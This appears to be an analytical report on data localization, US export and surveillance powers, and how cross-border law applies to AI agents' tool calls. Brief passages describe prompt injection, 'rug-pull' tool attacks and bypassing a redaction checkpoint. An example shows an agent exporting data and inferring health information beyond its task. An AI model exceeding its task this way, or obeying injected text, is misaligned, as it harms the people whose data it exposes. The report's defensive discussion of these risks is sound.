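On 18 February 2026 the State Department sent its diplomats a cable, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, telling them to lobby against foreign limits on how American technology companies handle data. Satter and Alper (2026) reported its contents for Reuters in *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*. The department argued that such laws disrupt data flows, raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and give governments control they can use for censorship. It cited the EU's GDPR as an example of "unnecessarily burdensome" restrictions. It also accused China of combining attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that help it spy on other countries.

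The censorship argument fits Russia and China, where localization keeps data within reach of the security services. It fits the GDPR poorly, because the GDPR does not require companies to keep data in Europe.

The cable also gave diplomats talking points for an alternative, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Mexico, Canada, Australia, Japan and others founded in 2022. The forum promotes certification, in which an approved body checks a company's privacy practices against a common standard. This would suit AI agents fairly well, since a deployer could limit an agent to certified tools regardless of which country each one runs in. But certification binds only the company, so it cannot stop a government from demanding the company's data, the problem that led the EU's Court of Justice to annul Privacy Shield in 2020.

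Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of a board that regulates the Dutch intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous administration had tried to woo European customers. In his view, the current one demands that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules when these hinder American business.

### Limits on bulk personal data

The United States restricts some data flows itself. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) carries out an order that President Biden signed in February 2024, and the Trump administration has kept it in force since April 2025. The rule covers dealings with six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers dealings with companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and people who mainly live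 there.

The rule applies to sensitive data about Americans once the amount passes a threshold. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* lists the thresholds:

- genomic data on more than 100 people
- biometric identifiers of more than 1,000 people, or precise locations of more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial data on more than 10,000 people
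- identifiers such as social security numbers for more than 100,000 people

Above these amounts, American companies may not sell the data to anyone the rule covers or give them any access to genomic data. They must meet federal security requirements to hire a supplier, employ someone or accept an active investor from a country of concern. The rule applies even to encrypted or anonymised data, and it has no minimum for some data about the government, such as precise locations around listed sites. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

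An agent could cross a threshold unnoticed because the rule adds up everything from the previous 12 months. If a hospital's agent sent the records of 50 new patients a day to a paid translation tool run by a Chinese company, it would pass 10,000 patients in under seven months. The hospital would then have to meet security requirements meant to keep such a supplier from accessing the data, which would be hard if the tool has to read the records to translate them. A free tool might fall outside the rule, which covers only commercial dealings involving payment or something else of value.

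The rule has wide exemptions, including ordinary financial services, payment data sent during online shopping, telecommunications, and routine administration between an American company and its foreign subsidiaries. It also does not require anyone to store data in the United States, so the hospital could keep its records in Ireland or Brazil.

### Limits on renting advanced chips

The second restriction concerns computing power. American rules already required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, says Chinese companies could use the rented chips to build AI for weapons, cyber-espionage and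 disinformation.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centers that share work across a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

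The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer, it then needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the chip supplier meets reporting requirements.

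Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, don't need a licence. It is unclear whether an agent that recommends a product and then buys it needs one.

This claim of authority is unusually broad. The Malaysian operator and the Chinese customer are both foreign, and the chips may be their contract's only link to the United States. Washington bases its claim on the origin of the technology, which is not a standard ground of jurisdiction, though it can also cite a threat to its security. The rule should still be effective because an operator that ignores it may be unable to buy its next generation of chips. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

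The same rule formally removes the controls on advanced model weights that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce. For now, the United States controls the chips that run powerful models more tightly than it controls the models.

### Cut-off and compelled access

The United States' most important powers over agents abroad come from having the providers based in the country. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) criticises European officials for treating two of these powers as one. With the cut-off power, the United States can stop a foreign customer's service. With compelled access, it can make the provider hand over the customer's data while the service continues, often without the customer knowing. The two powers rest on different laws, and a measure that protects against one may not protect against the other.

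The government can cut off a customer through sanctions or export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury ban American companies from dealing with a named person or organisation. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department block the supply of American technology to particular countries, uses or groups of users. The department did this in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models.

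Cloud providers rarely cut off service to named targets. In the best-known case, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had chosen to disconnect Khan, but corrected that statement after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service altogether.

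Chavez's other example comes from banking, where the United States uses such measures more often. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed barring the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The bank went into liquidation the next day, before the measure was final. It had already been fighting a Swiss order revoking its licence, so the American proposal was not the only cause.

The United States has two main legal routes for compelling access. The CLOUD Act of 2018 covers criminal investigations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers intelligence, and lets agencies require providers to secretly help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies can also tap foreign networks without a provider's help under a presidential order.

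Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but collection has continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and that its March approval remains valid for the full year despite the lapse. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that this would pre-empt the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the law. The main reform under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, so it would do little for the German manufacturer whose agent sends requests to an American model.

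### How a CLOUD Act order works

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. American investigators in a drug case had a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account, and Microsoft refused to hand over messages it kept in Dublin. A court held the company in contempt, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court (*United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018). A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores it.

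Suppose American prosecutors suspect the Chinese valve supplier of illegally reselling American parts to Iran. They want the German manufacturer's requests to its purchasing agent, which the American model provider has stored in Ireland.

1. **Jurisdiction.** The prosecutors need a crime that American courts can try and a provider that American courts have power over. The provider must also offer the public communication, storage or processing services, which probably includes a company that runs AI models for customers.
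2. **Choice of source.** Department policy is to ask a business customer directly if this is practical and won't compromise the investigation. The manufacturer is not a suspect, so the prosecutors might start there. But they cannot force a German company with no American presence to answer, and it might alert the supplier.
3. **Legal process.** Swire and Daskal, two American legal scholars, explain that the requirements depend on the data. A subpoena is enough for basic account details. Records such as the times of messages require a court order based on specific facts. For the contents, an independent judge must find probable cause that a crime took place and that the account contains evidence of it.
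4. **Notice.** The provider may tell the manufacturer about the order unless a judge forbids it, for example because the supplier might destroy evidence. Department policy generally limits such a ban to one year.
5. **Challenge.** The provider can ask the court to cancel the order because it is unlawful, too burdensome or in conflict with foreign law. In the last case, the court weighs the interests of both countries.
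6. **Disclosure.** If the challenge fails, the provider's staff retrieve the requests from Ireland and hand them over.

The order covers only data the provider has. If the provider deletes each request once the model has answered it, the prosecutors get nothing from earlier purchases. Detailed logs that an agent keeps for its user's benefit are therefore also available to investigators.

The requirement for a judge's approval makes the CLOUD Act less alarming than much European criticism suggests. The Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) adds that France, Spain, Britain and many other countries claim the same power over data abroad, and that the main treaty on cybercrime requires its members to have it. That is a good answer to the charge that the law is exceptional, but its effects are still lopsided because American companies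 hold data for customers all over the world, while few French companies hold the files of American hospitals.

American law also normally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications to a foreign government, even when German police are investigating a German suspect for a crime in Germany. The police must go through the US government, which can take many months. The CLOUD Act allows agreements that remove this obstacle for serious crimes, and those with Britain and Australia are in force. An agreement would also help with the conflict European companies face. According to CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*, the EU's data protection board holds that a foreign court's decision is not by itself a sufficient legal basis for sending personal data abroad.

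### What encryption and sovereign clouds can prevent

American providers have responded to European fears with "sovereign cloud" products, which are meant to limit foreign control over a customer's service and data. Amazon's European version has its own management and EU-resident staff. Microsoft promises to fight any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. One of Google's versions can run with no outside connection.

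Chavez concludes that these products can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it, but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Storing data in Europe does not prevent compelled access either. *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, from heise online, describes a legal opinion that University of Cologne scholars wrote for Germany's interior ministry. They found that US authorities can compel an American parent company to hand over data held by a German subsidiary it ultimately controls.

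Customer-held encryption keys are more useful. If only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act gives the government no new power to demand decryption. The Cologne scholars warn that a provider that deliberately cuts off its own access to the data could face penalties for failing to preserve evidence. But the large American providers openly sell this kind of encryption, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable.

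The keys help least with agents, because the customer has to decrypt whatever the model reads. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data from the machine's operator during processing, is starting to fix this problem for running models, but Chavez does not yet consider it a complete solution.

| Measure | Protection from a cut-off | Protection from compelled access |
|---|---|---|
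| Storing data in Europe | None | None if an American company controls the data |
| European staff and management | Some delay, and harder to hide | Little if the American parent keeps ultimate control |
| Customer-held keys | None | Strong for stored files, weak for what a model reads |
| Confidential computing | None | Promising for running models, but incomplete |
| Spare copy of the provider's code | Partners may be able to continue the service | None |
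| Cloud with no outside connection | Strong at first, but updates may stop | Strong, because the provider cannot reach the data remotely |

The last option offers the most protection but is the least suitable for agents. An agent in a sealed data center could search the manufacturer's own files, but it could not visit a supplier's website or place an order.

Chavez argues that European ownership rules, like those in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, also do little against either power. This is right about cut-offs, since the proposed rules don't cover chips or models, but less convincing about compelled access. Swire and Daskal say American prosecutors have no power over a European company that operates only in Europe, so a CLOUD Act order will not work on data that such a company controls and no American supplier can reach. But it is hard to find one large enough to replace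 an American provider, because European companies with relevant business in the United States could also be within reach of American prosecutors, according to the Cologne scholars.

### Is the American position inconsistent?

The American bulk data rule limits data flows much more narrowly than data localization does. A localization law keeps data at home regardless of who wants it elsewhere, whereas the American rule lets companies store data almost anywhere and restricts only a short list of recipients. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page fairly describes the programme as "what are effectively export controls". The difference from localization answers the charge that Washington condemns limits on data flows abroad while imposing its own, as far as Russia's localization law is concerned.

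The reply is much weaker against the GDPR, which is not a localization law either. Like the American rule, it restricts transfers because a foreign government might get hold of the data. American officials worry that Beijing can coerce Chinese companies, and European judges found that American agencies could collect too much data from American companies. The GDPR covers far more data and many more countries, so it costs businesses more. But the American rule is stricter in one respect, because it lists countries to which companies may never sell data and the GDPR does not.

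The Justice Department accepted in its 2019 paper on the CLOUD Act that nations have "legitimate interests in protecting data from other governments" that lack proper legal standards. If so, the disagreement with Europe is about whether the United States is one of those governments, and calling Europe's rules burdensome does not settle that. The chip rule further weakens the American case because it limits how much computing power data centers in any country, including America's allies, may sell to Chinese companies without a licence.

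### The four positions side by side

China, Russia and the EU can act most easily when a foreign agent reaches their territory or its provider wants their customers. The United States can often give orders directly to the provider. This advantage shrinks when an agent runs on an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded. If a German company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, Washington has no American model provider to give orders to, though the company would probably still want American chips.

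The United States can cut off other countries' access to technology, but it also depends on other countries for materials used to make that technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that in November 2025 Washington suspended an export control rule for a year. In return, China suspended its controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of other minerals, including gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

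| | China | Russia | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis of the claim** | Authority over territory and the equality of states | Protection from foreign threats, including harmful information | Individual rights and less dependence on foreign suppliers | National security and control of American companies and technology |
| **Data rule** | Some organisations must store data at home; larger or sensitive transfers need approval | Companies must first record citizens' data in Russia | Personal data may leave if it stays protected | Free by default, with limits on bulk sensitive data for six countries |
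| **Reach abroad** | Foreign companies that serve people in China, and data handling that harms Chinese interests | Foreign companies that process citizens' data by contract or consent | Foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and AI output used there | Data that companies under US jurisdiction control anywhere, and advanced chips wherever they are |
| **Main lever over foreign agents** | Blocking services, and pressure on companies with staff or assets in China | Blocking services and, from March 2027, reserving uses for Russian models | Fines and exclusion from the EU market | Ordering providers to cut off users or hand over data |
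| **Main dependence** | American advanced chips | Chinese open-weight models and imported chips | American cloud services, models and chips | Chinese rare earths and other minerals |

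## Can data localization work when an agent chooses its own tools?

Data localization can keep a company's stored records in a country, but an agent can still send their contents to foreign models and tools. A deployer can prevent much of this by approving the agent's tools in advance, removing personal data before it reaches the model, or running the model locally. These measures make the agent less capable or more expensive, and none helps when the task itself requires sending data abroad.

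The data rules of all four powers generally depend on the sender knowing who will receive the data, so that it can sign a contract with the recipient, notify a regulator or check who owns the recipient. In the valve purchase, the German manufacturer had no chance to do any of this before the model picked a translation tool in Singapore.

Some transfers are exempt from these steps, including most transfers to countries with an EU adequacy decision and transfers of small amounts of ordinary personal information from China. But an agent that picks tools by how well they work may make transfers that aren't exempt.

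In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Lancaster University professor Keivan Navaie describes a user who asks an agent to arrange a follow-up with a doctor. The agent uploads the doctor's last message to a summarising service, sends an Italian phrase to a translation service outside the European Economic Area, and stores a searchable version of the message for later. It also reads a discharge note that mentions diabetes and adds the label "endocrinology" to the mailbox. In doing so, the agent exports personal data and creates new health data.

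### Six points where data can leave

Companies that replace older software with an agent may not notice all the new routes by which data can leave. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a credit business whose agent sent customers' data through a retrieval store and a model server, neither of which was part of the rule-based program it replaced. A retrieval store is a searchable copy of a company's documents, from which the scaffolding fetches passages for the model to read.

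The valve purchase has at least six points where data could leave a country. Suppose the manufacturer also has offices in Shanghai, Moscow and Chicago that use the same agent.

| Point | What may leave | A rule that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The employee's request and any names in it | China: a request from Shanghai to the model in Ireland is a data export, though it may need no procedure |
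| Retrieval store | Contact lists and old orders | Russia: the Moscow office may not record citizens' details first in a store abroad |
| Model server | Everything the model reads | EU: there is no transfer abroad while the server is in Ireland, but there is one if the provider moves the work to Virginia |
| Tool call | Text to translate, or a completed order form | EU: names sent to Singapore normally need standard contractual clauses. United States: the Chicago office faces limits on bulk sensitive data if a Chinese company runs the tool |
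| Memory | Facts the agent keeps for later tasks | EU: the GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, and its transfer rules apply if the memory is abroad |
| Log | A record of each step, sometimes with the data itself | United States: prosecutors can use the CLOUD Act if an American provider holds the log |

Guda and colleagues consider the model server the hardest of these points to control. Another company often runs it, sometimes in another country, and it receives whatever the agent sends.

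The manufacturer needs a log to show where its data went, and the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But a complete log is another copy of the data, and that copy may itself be stored abroad. Navaie's proposed log would record the categories of data and their destinations, so it would not have to copy every document.

The order form is a special case because sending it abroad is the purpose of the task. The Chinese supplier needs a delivery address and someone to call. The manufacturer could give a general office number instead of an employee's name, but it would still have to send some information to China to place the order.

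### Agentic tool sovereignty

In 2025 the European Law Blog published "Agentic Tool Sovereignty", an article by L. Jones about keeping lawful control over the tools that an agent calls across borders. Jones argues that the AI Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for agents that choose such tools themselves. Donnelly summarizes and partly accepts this argument in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, written for Enzai, which sells AI compliance software.

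The Act mainly divides duties between providers and deployers, but an agent also depends on the maker of its framework and on the companies that run its tools, some of which don't know that an agent is using them. The argument is that this creates what Jones calls a "many hands problem": nobody sees all the agent's decisions and data flows, so responsibility is divided among too many companies for any of them to exercise it.

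The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but the provider can't have an agreement in place with a supplier that the agent first finds during a task. The Act's duty to reassess a high-risk system after an unforeseen change is also hard to apply. Donnelly thinks it would be absurd to reassess an agent every time it called a new tool. But if a new tool never triggered a reassessment, an agent could become much riskier without anyone checking it.

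A deployer can avoid most of these problems by choosing the tools in advance. The manufacturer could sign contracts with three translation services, check where each one processes data, and let the model choose among them. Software outside the model would block calls to any other service. The provider of a high-risk agent could likewise assess a fixed set of tools before selling the agent, so that calling one of them would not be an unforeseen change.

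European regulators already expect companies to exercise this kind of control. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Iglesias writes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must design and document the data flows. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the guidance's recommended safeguards include catalogues of services and lists of permitted ones. A company that gives its agent an open catalogue could therefore hardly blame the model for where the data went.

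The reply refutes the broadest version of Jones's argument, since the Act can work for an agent with a fixed set of tools. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* also confirms that the existing rules apply to agents. However, approved-tool lists have two weaknesses.

First, some tools on the list, such as a web browser, may let the agent reach almost any website. The manufacturer could limit the browser to approved sites, but the agent's task was to find a new supplier, whose site would not have been approved yet. A better compromise is to let the agent read any site but restrict what it sends. Navaie recommends filters on outgoing data and geofencing, which blocks transfers to certain places. Even then, a search query may reveal something about the company's plans.

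Second, an approved tool can change, so a list of approved tools may be out of date within months. A tool's operator may move to another country or hire a foreign subcontractor, so Navaie advises companies to demand notice of each change as it happens instead of a quarterly email. Guda and colleagues cite research on "rug-pull" attacks, in which a tool starts behaving differently after users have come to trust it.

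Jones's argument remains strong for agents that must search openly to be useful. The deployer can either give up some of that usefulness or accept transfers it has not vetted, and the law cannot remove the drawbacks of either choice. The law could, however, give more detailed instructions. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* calls for technical standards on how agents should manage personal data as they move between contexts.

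### Removing personal data before the model sees it

Guda and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on removing personal data. Their agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Previously, staff and a rule-based program handled roughly 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days.

Software in the company's own controlled environment extracted the fields needed for the check from an applicant's documents, and the company never sent the documents themselves to the model. A *redaction proxy*, a program between the company and the model, then removed personal details from those fields or replaced them with tokens, codes that stand in for the real values. The model worked only with the redacted fields, and the company kept the list that matched tokens to people.

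The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day. Human reviewers finished the rest within a week, so some of these applicants may have waited longer than under the old system. Redaction caused part of this delay, because the model received only the extracted fields and could not decide cases that depended on anything else in the documents. Guda and colleagues do not count these cases separately, but they made up at most about a fifth of the total and perhaps far less.

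Redaction also made the system more secure. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides text in a document, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. An attacker has much less room to do this when the model receives a few short fields instead of whole documents, but could still plant an instruction in a field.

The company had more trouble proving what its agents had done. The tools kept logs, but nobody could match the entries to applicants until the team changed every tool to carry a case number. The safeguards also depend on every request passing through the same checkpoint. An engineer's script that contacts a tool or the model directly may bypass both the redaction and the log, which Guda and colleagues consider the main practical danger. Their findings come from one American deployment, described by people who worked on it, and its operational records are confidential. The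 findings are good evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it fails.

The German manufacturer could use the same method. The model would learn only that "contact 7" handles deliveries, and the manufacturer's own software would insert the real name when it submitted the order. How much this helps depends on whose law applies:

- **Russia:** The Moscow office could record citizens' details in a Russian database first and send only tokens to Ireland. This fits the localization rule well.
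- **European Union:** Guda and colleagues treat the redacted data as no longer personal, which is too simple. The manufacturer can still trace each token to a person, so the data remains personal in its hands. Whether it is also personal for the model provider depends on whether the provider could realistically identify anyone.
- **China:** Redaction may reduce the amount of personal information the Shanghai office exports. It does little for "important data", which can be sensitive without mentioning anybody.
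- **United States:** The bulk data rule applies even to anonymised data, so removing names does not by itself free the Chicago office from it.

### Local models and sealed servers

A *regional model server* runs the model in a chosen country or group of countries. The Irish data center in the valve purchase already does this for the EU. The server does not stop the agent from calling a tool in Singapore or exempt the data from the CLOUD Act. It also limits the customer to the models the provider has installed in that region.

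A customer can go further by running an open-weight model on its own computers. *AI for Public Services* describes a platform from the non-profit Bayes Impact that lets public bodies do this with models such as Gemma 4 and Mistral. Some of Bayes Impact's government partners cannot send data to an outside AI service, so their only alternative to a local model may be no agent, which makes a somewhat weaker model easier to accept. But the customer has to pay for the computers and keep them secure, and it cannot use models whose developers do not release the weights.

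With *confidential computing*, the model can stay abroad on shielded hardware. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests an *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement of what hardware and software is running there. This can protect data from a foreign data center's staff better than a promise about location does. It may still break a localization law, because the data leaves the country even if nobody abroad can read it. The customer also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, which is often American. Confidential computing doesn't protect data that the agent sends to a tool on an ordinary server.

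### Separating computation from authority

In *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?*, Das (2026) suggests controlling what an agent may do instead of where it computes. The September 2026 proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard and expires on 14 March 2027 unless Das updates it.

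Das separates the "Compute Plane", which may be anywhere, from the "Authority Plane", which decides whether an action may take effect. A company, a regulator or several bodies together could control the Authority Plane. In the valve purchase the design would work like this:

1. The model in Ireland proposes an order for 500 valves, which has no effect yet.
2. The manufacturer's approval system in Germany checks the supplier, quantity, price and destination against company policy.
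3. If the order passes, the system issues a permit for that exact order. The permit expires soon and works only once.
4. A gateway between the manufacturer and the internet compares the outgoing order with the permit. If someone has changed 500 to 5,000, the gateway blocks the order.
5. The gateway marks the permit as used and then releases the order, so the agent cannot reuse the permit if it tries again after a crash.

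The manufacturer could use the same procedure for any tool call that sends data to Singapore. To limit delays, Das would complete slow checks in advance, such as verifying the gateway's hardware, and leave only a short local comparison for when the agent acts. Das does not promise a particular speed in the draft and says that any such claim would require testing the specific system.

Das has published software that tests the design. In one test, 32 simultaneous attempts use the same permit, and only one should succeed. The countries in the tests are invented labels. The tests can show that the permit system follows its own rules, but not that a real regulator would accept it.

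The design is better at preventing unauthorised actions than at keeping data private, because the model in Ireland must still read the contact list before it can propose anything. Das acknowledges that the design does not hide readable data from the computer processing it, override foreign law or end dependence on foreign providers. The design also fails if the agent can reach the internet without passing through the gateway. A signature can show who vouched for a server's location, but it cannot prove where the server is.

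The manufacturer already has much of this control because the scaffolding runs on its own computers and can refuse any tool call. Das's permits would also protect against changes and repeated use. They would matter more to a company that rents the whole agent from a foreign provider, which would otherwise control both the model and its actions.

Patents could slow adoption. Das disclosed two pending patent applications in *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-child-safe-rendering-finality* (2026). If the IETF adopted a standard that needed the patents, Das would license them on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee.

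### What localization costs

There is little good evidence on what localization costs an agent's deployer. In IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), French government inspectors list sovereignty among the constraints that the gains from AI must offset. They also found that the costs of AI projects are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts. In one public service programme, AI-powered document search cut average response times from 19 days to three. A gain of that size could justify fairly expensive local hosting, but smaller benefits might not.

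The credit company's results give a rough idea of how much capability an agent might lose, but they concern redaction rather than local servers. Localization could strengthen or weaken security. Redaction made prompt injection harder, but a small hospital that moves its agent from a large provider to its own computers takes on security work that it may do worse than the provider did. A useful study would give the same agent the same tasks with and without localization, then compare the price, the errors and the successful attacks.

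### Which aims localization can still serve

Localization still works well for giving domestic authorities access to data, including for surveillance. If a company must keep its original records in Russia or China, inspectors and security services can read them there even after an agent has sent copies to other countries.

*Keeping data from foreign governments* is much harder, because those governments must be unable to reach the model, tools, memory and logs as well as the stored files.

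Localizing data also does little to keep services running if a foreign provider can withdraw the model. The Oxford Internet Institute contrasts advanced AI with decentralised technologies such as printing and email, which no single gatekeeper can easily take away. A local copy of the company's files would only make it easier to start again with another provider.

Localization can help domestic industry by bringing customers to local data centers, but it does not give those data centers competitive models or chips. After a decade of localization, Russian developers still rely heavily on Chinese model weights.

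For privacy, location matters less than what the agent does with the data. In Navaie's example, the agent could have inferred the illness from the discharge note just as easily on a computer inside the hospital. Navaie's main remedy is a "purpose lock", which stops the agent or refers the decision to a person when the agent tries to go beyond the original task. The lock would work the same way in any country.

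## What happens when two countries' laws require opposite things?

No international court routinely decides which law prevails when two countries require opposite things of the same company. In many apparent conflicts, the company can satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. When obeying one law means breaking the other, national courts apply their own law, sometimes after weighing the other country's interests, and companies often obey the government that can punish them most.

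### True conflicts and overlaps

The US Supreme Court set a strict test for a conflict between two countries' laws in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). British reinsurers argued that American competition law should not apply to arrangements they had made in London, because British law allowed them. The court found no conflict because British law did not require the arrangements, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making them.

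By this test, most of the rules that touch the valve purchase merely overlap. If the German manufacturer's Shanghai office exchanges staff records with an office in Ireland, it may need to follow a Chinese procedure to send them and use European standard contractual clauses to receive others. Doing both is tedious but possible. A company facing many overlapping rules can also apply the strictest one everywhere. Watney's *Digital Sovereignty and Cross-Border Compliance in Internet Governance* gives the example of Microsoft, which extended its GDPR measures to markets outside Europe. This raised its costs but reduced the risk of conflicting obligations.

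The approach fails when one country demands a file and another forbids handing it over, because neither rule is the stricter one.

### One country orders disclosure, another forbids it

An American order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls anywhere in the world. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. The GDPR's other grounds for transfers still apply, so a company can sometimes comply without a treaty request, for example under the exception for legal claims, but it also needs a lawful basis for disclosing the data. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

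Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains the same ban for personal information. Unlike the European rule, Article 36 also covers non-personal data, such as a machine's error log. Companies can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and may lose their licence.

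The European and Chinese rules mainly push foreign investigators to ask the local government first, and neither bans disclosure outright. Conflicts arise when investigators go straight to the company because the official route can take months and may end in a refusal.

### How American courts weigh foreign law

*Comity* is the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws without being strictly required to. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers were sued in Iowa over a plane crash and refused to hand over documents from France, because a French law forbade giving commercial information to foreign courts outside treaty channels. The US Supreme Court held that such a law does not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. It pointed judges to five factors: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in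 the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's important interests would suffer more.

Some courts also consider how much hardship the company would face, which depends on whether the foreign government enforces its ban. France has given American judges little reason to expect serious hardship. The best-known conviction under its law, in 2007, led to a fine of €10,000.

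Chinese law has not reliably protected companies either. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on each of three Chinese banks for refusing to produce records about a company suspected of helping to finance North Korea's weapons programme. The banks said that Chinese law required investigators to request the records through the Chinese government, but the trial judge had found that such a request would probably be futile.

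A foreign legal ban can still reduce the penalty for disobeying a court order. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company should not automatically lose its case when Swiss secrecy law had stopped it from producing documents and it had tried in good faith to get permission to release them.

A separate defence, *foreign sovereign compulsion*, can protect a company whose government ordered the conduct at issue. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices and won about $147 million. The manufacturers said the Chinese government had required it. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law "respectful consideration" but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case on comity grounds, after concluding that Chinese law had required the price fixing.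 Permission or encouragement would not have been enough, which gives governments a reason to issue explicit orders to their companies.

### China's blocking rules

A blocking rule is a law that forbids compliance with certain foreign laws or orders. In April 2026, China issued rules against foreign states' "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the rules forbid any organisation or individual to carry out measures that exercise such jurisdiction, or to help carry them out.

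Both reported uses of the rules so far were against the EU. China's justice ministry applied them in May to the European Commission's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and in August to an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to take over the German retailer Ceconomy. The Commission had asked Chinese entities for information located in China. According to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026), the ministry called the requests "extensive and unnecessary" and banned compliance with immediate effect.

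This is a true conflict because EU law lets the Commission fine a company that gives incomplete answers in such an investigation, while China may punish the company if it breaks the Chinese ban. Makarychev (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists fines, cancelled visas, frozen assets and limits on trade and investment among the possible penalties for foreign companies.

The EU, like the United States, will use a company within its reach to get data from outside its territory, which weakens European complaints about American orders. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a Commission demand for emails that Nuctech's European subsidiaries kept on servers in China.

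### An American order for the purchasing agent's logs

Suppose again that American prosecutors suspect the Chinese valve supplier of illegally reselling American parts to Iran. They want the purchasing agent's logs of its dealings with the supplier. The American model provider holds some of these logs in Ireland. The German manufacturer's Shanghai office keeps others on its own server, and the prosecutors demand those through the manufacturer's Chicago office.

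| Comity factor | Logs in Ireland | Logs in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Moderate, because they show what the supplier offered the manufacturer and not what it sold to Iran | Higher if the office discussed other shipments with the supplier |
| Specificity | Good if the order names one supplier and a period | The same |
| Origin of the information | Mostly Germany and China, which counts against disclosure | China, which counts against disclosure |
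| Another way to get it | A treaty request to Ireland, which may be slow | A request to Beijing, which may refuse |
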